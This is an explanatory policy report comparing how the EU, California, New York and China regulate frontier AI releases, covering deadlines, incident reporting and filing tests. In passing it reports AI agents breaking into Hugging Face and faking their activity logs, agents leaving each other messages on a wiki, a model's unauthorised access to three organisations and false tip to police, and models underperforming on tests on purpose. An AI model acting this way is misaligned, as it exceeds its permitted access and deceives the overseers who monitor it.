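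Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the text of the main duties. A developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion.

The Act changed in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that it did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models. The Omnibus also clarified the AI Office's role in supervising products built on a model from the same company, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. OpenAI's ChatGPT is an example of such a product.

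Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or by other adequate means. The European Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties and show that its own method of complying is adequate.

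### The Code as a release calendar

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for two main documents. A framework describes how the company manages risk across its models, and a model report makes the case for releasing a particular model.

The framework ties safeguards to levels of risk, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does. In it, the developer must also estimate when it will reach the next level and explain whether outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to release. The developer must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office must receive it within five business days of that confirmation.

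The model report is due by the time the model enters the market. It contains the test results, the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

A developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim report and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The interim report must include the reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the wider risks, so the developer can postpone only the supporting detail.

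Suppose a new developer settles its training plan on Monday 11 January 2027 and sees that the run will pass 10^25 operations. It uses all the time the rules allow and plans to launch worldwide on 15 June. The calendar below ignores public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer learns that the model will pass the threshold |
| 25 January | Last day to notify the Commission |
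| 22 February | Last day to confirm the framework |
| 1 March | Last day to give the AI Office the framework |
| 12 April to 7 May | Public call for outside evaluators, if the developer has found none |
| 10 May to 4 June | Outside evaluators test the model |
| 15 June | Launch; the model report is due |
| 6 July | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office accepts a late one |

The AI Office learns of this model 141 days before launch but may not see the safety argument until launch day. The developer does not have to wait for an answer at any step. A company that already has a framework and tests its models carefully might lose no time.

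Outside evaluation is the step most likely to affect the launch date. The Code suggests 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, and finding evaluators can take another 20. Both can overlap with other work, but a serious problem found on 4 June would leave only 11 days to fix it.

The report's deadline also gives developers a reason to exclude Europeans from a limited release. Supplying a model to even one European bank would probably count as placing it on the market, so the report would be due at the preview. A preview limited to American customers would avoid this.

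### Autonomy, loss of control and outside tests

The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer therefore has to consider whether its model can evade oversight, copy itself or improve itself, and whether it tends to deceive people. By contrast, the benchmark in the US order of June 2026 covers only cyber ability.

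The report must also mention changes that make safeguards less effective, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. UK AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can solve long problems without writing anything down would be relevant here. Evaluators must reduce the chance that a model deceives them, for example by doing badly on tests on purpose, but the Code can't provide a reliable method for this.

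Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed or the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer itself decides whether to release the model. Under the Code it must not go ahead if it judges the risk unacceptable, but a developer that is too optimistic about its own model could write a complete report and launch on time.

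### Incident deadlines

The Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

| Harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

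The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the imagined developer learned on 20 July that its model had broken into another company, its first report would be due on 25 July. If the incident was still unresolved, an update would be due by 22 August.

The five-day period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so the signs OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in would not have started it.

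### What the AI Office can do

Developers have had to follow these rules for new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the powers it gained on that date. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It normally starts with a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

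Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A developer also risks a fine if it gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Commission can do this because it learns from the notification that a model is coming.

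The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released four major models within three weeks. A team of that size could read the reports but would struggle to test every model thoroughly.

The EU's procedure would also be slower than the US action against Fable 5. A dialogue lets the developer correct mistakes and propose a smaller remedy, but it would be less suitable if a released model were causing serious harm every hour.

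### The first uses of these powers

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the questions covered protection against theft, outside evaluators' access, and monitoring after release. A separate set of questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies.

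The Commission did not name the recipients. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but that others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about another case, in which its agents had left each other messages on a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz. Cornelißen writes that the Commission would not give the date of the report, and that OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the case weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Without the date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported in time. On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

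By October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as well. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient.

Legal experts disagree on whether the Act applies to these incidents. They happened during testing, which is likely one obstacle because the Act applies to developers that place models on the European market. The Commission therefore has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, than over the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. If the Commission has no power over models in testing, the incident rules do not cover the stage at which most of the known incidents of 2026 occurred.

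There is no public report that the Commission has formally evaluated a model under the Act, fined a developer or restricted a release. Its only known enforcement has been to ask questions, and as far as outsiders can tell, this has not changed any release date.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's selected partners did. It got Astra within about a week of launch.

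### Do the rules delay European releases?

The best evidence is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for Britain. That is about 41 releases for the EU and 26 for Britain, so the 68 cases that GovAI examined probably count the two separately.

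GovAI tentatively names regulation, mostly data protection law, as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases, and other factors such as computing shortages or language support in nine. Models that handle images, audio or video faced more barriers than text models. The report found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay.

Most delays did not involve the highest-ranked model at the time. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, which reached European users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late, though software developers in the EU could use it from the start.

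Several EU laws and some American decisions have kept AI products from Europeans. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* and TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* describe older cases, and Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) covers a newer one.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's multimodal Llama | Withheld, though Meta planned to offer it in Britain | Data protection law |
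| Apple Intelligence | Months late | Competition law, according to Apple |
| Google's AI Overviews | Nine months late, and at first in only some countries | Several EU laws, according to the company |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Closed to European customers for about 11 days | US government request |
| Claude Fable 5 | Offline for 19 days, as it was everywhere | US export controls |
| Claude Mythos 5 | ENISA waited about three months | Anthropic's limited release and US controls |

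None of these delays came from the Act's safety rules for frontier models. Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open some features to competitors. Markeviciute (2026) notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies often cite this law, data protection and the AI Act together. This makes the AI Act look responsible for more than the evidence supports.

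GovAI found no public model that reached the EU or Britain late in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does. The events of June, just after its data end, fit this view. The AI Act can't solve this problem, because it allows the EU to penalise a developer for launching without a report but not to require a developer to launch.

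But the study is weak evidence about the future. The rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period it covered, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warn that enforcement could create new barriers. GovAI also relied on public sources, and a company may publicly blame regulation when its product is not ready.

### The arguments over the rules

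Industry groups argue that Europe regulates before it knows what the problems are. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology companies and concludes that rules made in advance slow access to frontier models. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that a third of surveyed European developers at small companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not. These burdens may be real, but respondents mostly blamed data handling and safety checks on their own products, which are separate from a frontier developer's model report.

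A better objection is that the Act's main penalty depends on judgements that developers can't predict. The Code requires risks to be "acceptable" but sets no common standard, and a fine of 3% of turnover could make a cautious company delay a European launch until its lawyers are satisfied. John Lidiard, one of GovAI's authors, told Markeviciute that policymakers should count delayed access as a drawback when they design rules.

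Supporters reply that developers should delay a product that isn't ready. The consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb told TechRepublic that developers need to make products that protect users' safety and privacy. The Georgetown research centre CSET calls the Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and suggests that it could shape expectations elsewhere.

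Many European policymakers also suspect that companies hold products back to make a political point, according to CEPA. Meta released Llama in Britain but not in the EU, despite similar data protection laws, which could fit that suspicion. GovAI's explanation is that EU regulators enforced those laws more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to AI. This fits the later fall in delays, since companies would release more as the rules became clearer.

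Other supporters want the AI Office to do more. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, so his complaint may be about timing. Earlier reports would help the office respond to incidents, but it would need more evaluators to check many launches in advance without causing the delays that industry fears.

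## California and New York: publish at launch, report incidents within days

California and New York require many of the same documents as the EU, but developers publish most of them. No state official has to review them before a launch. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The veto that led to SB 53

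California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the bill would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, undergo yearly outside audits, and have a kill switch. OpenAI's leaders opposed the bill, and eight California members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

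Critics also worried that the bill's fixed computing threshold could end up covering routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, still uses a fixed threshold but requires a state department to recommend updates every year.

### What a developer must do before launch

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The 10,000-chip cluster that would pass the EU's threshold in 12 days would take about 116 days to pass California's. Most of the bill's duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

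A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models' weights and decides whether a model is ready for release or extensive internal use. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

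The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information is enough.

"Deploy" means giving outsiders access for purposes other than developing or evaluating the model. A developer can send an unreleased model to UK AISI without publishing anything, but it must publish a report if it previews the model for paying customers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview would have counted as a deployment, although only about 20 companies had access.

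No official has to approve the report, and there is no waiting period. The strictest condition on a launch may be one the developer wrote itself. If its framework prohibits releasing a model without certain safeguards, releasing one without them breaks state law.

But a developer can change its framework and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. On a literal reading, it could relax a rule on 1 June, launch on 2 June and explain the change on 1 July. The transparency report might reveal the change earlier, because it must describe assessments made under the framework.

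Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The public can't obtain them through a records request.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

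The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who noticed something alarming in a training run might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations, but not all dangerous behaviour is illegal.

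The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $1 billion in revenue, that is 0.1% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but they don't face these penalties.

### New York's changes to the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The earlier text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), would have prohibited releasing a model if this created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban.

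The developer would have made the first judgement, and the state would have had to persuade a court that it was wrong, so this was not a licence either. But for a model like GPT-5.6, prosecutors could have cited UK AISI's repeated discovery of universal jailbreaks as evidence of unreasonable risk. Under the amended law, they would need to show something else, such as a misleading statement or a breach of OpenAI's own framework.

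The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions and publication duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the later start gives developers more time to prepare.

| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | RAISE Act, earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | No | Yes |
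| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Court orders against a developer's safety violations | Not provided | Not provided | Available |

New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the programme's costs. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a licence. Each statement lasts up to two years, so a developer doesn't need a new one for each model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

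A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the documents and can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, so New York could become stricter than California without a new statute. Developers need the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

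- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The fourth kind excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it.

On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold". The first three kinds of incident clearly did not apply, because nobody died or was injured and there was no sign of $1 billion in damage.

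The fourth is less clear. Later that month, an independent report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. The agents did this during a cybersecurity test that was not designed to provoke deception, so the exclusion may not apply. The state would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Its argument for requiring a report was plausible but uncertain.

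If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would probably have met both states' deadlines. It identified its own models as responsible on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August in California and, under New York's 72-hour limit, by 23 July. OpenAI had disclosed the incident publicly by 21 July. New York's 72 hours can also start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which may lead to disputes over early warning signs like those OpenAI saw in May.

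The earlier RAISE text would have been more likely to cover the break-in. It listed autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that California had also narrowed its rule, requiring reports of hacking only in cases of physical harm.

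In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in but probably not the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police. The request also addresses only part of the problem, because SB 53's incident form already includes a question about internal use and the law's high threshold for harm is the greater obstacle.

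### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 only partly explains why developers published system cards with their major releases in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI issued them before the law existed, and the legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. The law penalizes developers that stop publishing or mislead readers.

The closest case to a launch dispute came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore SB 53, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance". The group replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the launch. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the law, and there is no public report of a penalty over the release.

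No launch is known to have moved because of SB 53. There is also no public case of a developer missing its incident-reporting deadline, but this is weak evidence of compliance because incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised totals in 2027. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

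California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) says the suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on SB 53's definition of an incident, so it may cover conduct that the reporting rule missed. The suit is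 not publicly known to have delayed any release.

### Checking what developers publish

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study from November, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. According to the study, California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, so the study draws on useful expertise but is not entirely independent of the companies and officials it discusses.

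Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". The state has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York dropped a similar requirement, but Illinois kept one in S.B. 315, the third law of this kind.

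The METR and Redwood investigation shows the limits of voluntary access. OpenAI let the researchers examine an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Their findings about the agents are valuable, but regulators would also need to know how the company responded.

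Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years. If a problem emerges, investigators for the attorney general may be able to compare what the company knew with what it published. This would help more with punishing a misleading report than with catching it before a launch.

### The federal effort to override state laws

The Trump administration wants Congress to preempt many state AI laws, so that federal law would override them. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it. Supporters then proposed putting preemption in a defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general opposed this in a letter, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to create a task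 force to challenge state laws in court, and proposed limiting some federal funds for states with "onerous" rules.

The White House (2026) asked Congress in March for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. It argued that states should not regulate AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud. SB 53 would probably be vulnerable to preemption under this proposal, but parts of California's suit against OpenAI might survive.

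The main argument for preemption is that companies can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. Thierer adds in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that one or two large states can effectively regulate the whole country, because companies will follow the strictest rules everywhere. He warns that costly local policies would hurt the United States in the AI race.

The attorneys general reply that AI poses serious risks, especially to children, and that states need to be free to respond. CSIS argues that Congress can learn from the states' experiments. The strictest proposals have generally failed, while more modest ones that resemble existing industry practice have become law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

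These laws look like a small burden, though Thierer is right that a large state's rules can spread nationally. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and a developer could meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Illinois's evaluation requirement better supports the argument that a patchwork of state laws burdens developers. SB 53 partly addresses that problem by letting California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict.

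An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and in September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, developers could launch on the same dates but would have fewer legal duties to tell the public about the risks.

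## China: filing with the regulator before public launch

In China, a company must file a chatbot with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before offering it to the public, and the CAC can reject the filing. California and New York let a developer launch as soon as it has published the required documents. No rule in the United States, Britain or the EU comes as close to approval before release as China's.

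The filing requirement comes from a regulation in force since August 2023, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. That description could cover almost any public chatbot.

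### From self-assessment to a filing number

The Interim Measures don't explicitly require a company to wait for permission. Article 17 relies on an older rule about recommendation algorithms, which lets a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. Article 23 deals separately with services that need an administrative permit, so on paper, filing is a weaker requirement than licensing.

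The waiting comes from a separate procedure for large models. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, outlines how a filing moves from the provincial to the national regulator. Together with press reports on the testing, it suggests these steps:

1. The company assesses its own training data, the model's answers and its protections for users.
2. It submits the results to the CAC's provincial office.
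3. Local officials put their own questions to the model and review its training data and safety processes.
4. The provincial office passes the file up to the national office.
5. If the service passes, the national office publishes its filing number on a public list.

Officials don't have to explain why a model failed, and the Interim Measures set no deadline for them to respond. A company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed only after months of "guessing and adjusting", according to NBC Chicago.

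An app that calls a model already on the list only has to register with the local office. It must then display the model's name and its filing or registration number. In November 2026 Apple added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026).

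After launch, the CAC and other departments can still inspect a service, demand details of its training data and algorithms, and suspend it if the provider refuses to correct a violation. They can also have foreign services blocked.

### Uses that need no filing

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Internal corporate use, military research and overseas operations are outside the system, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*. A developer could therefore use a new model internally for months, or sell it abroad, without filing.

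Most new versions of a model also avoid a separate filing. ChinaTalk notes that the registry tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. The CAC's figures are consistent with this. In September and October 2026 it added 133 services and recorded a change to only one existing entry, although Chinese developers update their models every few months. Filing therefore mainly delays a company's first public product.

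### The tests in the national standard

Companies and officials can take their tests from GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's English translation of the standard, warns that the stricter parts may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. Still, ignoring the standard would be risky for a company, because it is written to support filing.

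It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services, such as medical information

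The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by avoiding every sensitive subject. Even so, Euronews (2024) reported that the most popular chatbots declined questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

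Testers draw random samples from these questions. The last two columns below show an imaginary chatbot.

| Test | Smallest sample | Required result | Chatbot's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, as judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 931 safe (93.1%) | Pass |
| Safe answers, as judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 942 safe (94.2%) | Pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) | Pass |
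| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 21 refused (7%) | Fail |

This chatbot fails because it refuses too many questions. It may refuse at most 15 of the last 300 but refused 21, so its developer has to get it to answer at least six more. If loosening the filters also makes the model answer four more of the questions it should refuse, it will fail the third test instead.

The 90% pass mark is more lenient than it looks, because one score covers all 31 risks. If a 2,000-question bank has only the minimum 50 questions on subversion, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5%. Officials would hardly overlook that failure, so their own questions probably matter more than the published pass mark.

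Companies may also have to prepare far more test questions than the minimum. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report from the same year that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 questions, at least ten times the number in the later standard. Either the demands have eased or officials expect more than the standard requires.

The rest of the assessment covers data and user protection. A company can't train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 training items, at least 96% must be acceptable. The company needs consent to train on personal information, and users must have an easy way to keep their conversations out of training.

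### Waiting times and the number of services

The best public estimate, from ChinaTalk, is that filing typically takes two to five months but varies widely. In its notices, the CAC counts completed filings but not applications or rejections, so outsiders can't work out how long a particular model was delayed or what share of applications fail.

The number of filed services has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counts 302 at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 a year later. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 registered apps.

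The regulator completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. The pace rose from 48 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, to 133 in September and October. Officials can handle more cases, but each company may still wait as long. Few of the 1,245 services can be frontier models, because only a handful of Chinese companies build them.

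### Open weights

The Interim Measures regulate services and do not mention weights, so a company that only uploads weights for others to download probably doesn't have to file. A company that uses those weights to run a public chatbot in mainland China does have to file. The US framework of August 2026 also exempts open models.

According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, one day ahead of schedule. Few other releases in 2026 had a public planned date.

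Kimi K3 was released early even though it was not harmless. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) quotes a joint US and British government analysis which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. The same analysis rated the best Chinese models well behind the best American ones at cyberattacks. Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped the release and evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable.

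Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was more careful with GLM-5.3 in August. It announced the model's cyber abilities before publishing the weights and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company disclosed flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and admitted it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. There is no report that the CAC asked Zhipu to announce the abilities before publishing the weights.

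Some Chinese scholars want the state to decide which models developers can release openly. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers would file basic open models, while more advanced ones would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally not release the most sensitive models openly. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of any weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

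Neither proposal is law, but the Commerce Ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. China also has new export controls on AI. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* described them as "not the end of open weight".

Webster suggests that Beijing can wait. Leading Chinese models are thought to be about six months behind American ones, so any new danger should appear in the United States first. A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale. That argument is less reassuring, because weights stay available once released, while hardware gets cheaper.

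### Dangerous capabilities and incident reports

None of the 31 risks in the standard concerns whether a model can help build a biological weapon, break into a network or evade human control. Test questions about terrorism may touch on biological weapons, but testers grade the model's answers rather than its capabilities. A model as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview could therefore pass if its answers were acceptable. The standard also requires companies to check for backdoors and watch for attacks on the model, but these measures mainly protect the service.

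In July 2026 President Xi Jinping warned of "loss of control", his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. The *Forum* adds that his speech doesn't clearly show concern about misaligned models in the sense that AI safety researchers use. By September the regulator had also flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks, Concordia AI reports.

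According to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework was released that month and extends to AI agents and open-source models. Version 2.0, from September 2025, had more than 30 measures, including a way to roll a model back to an earlier version (Geopolitechs, *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). Neither version is known to have added a test of dangerous abilities to the filing process.

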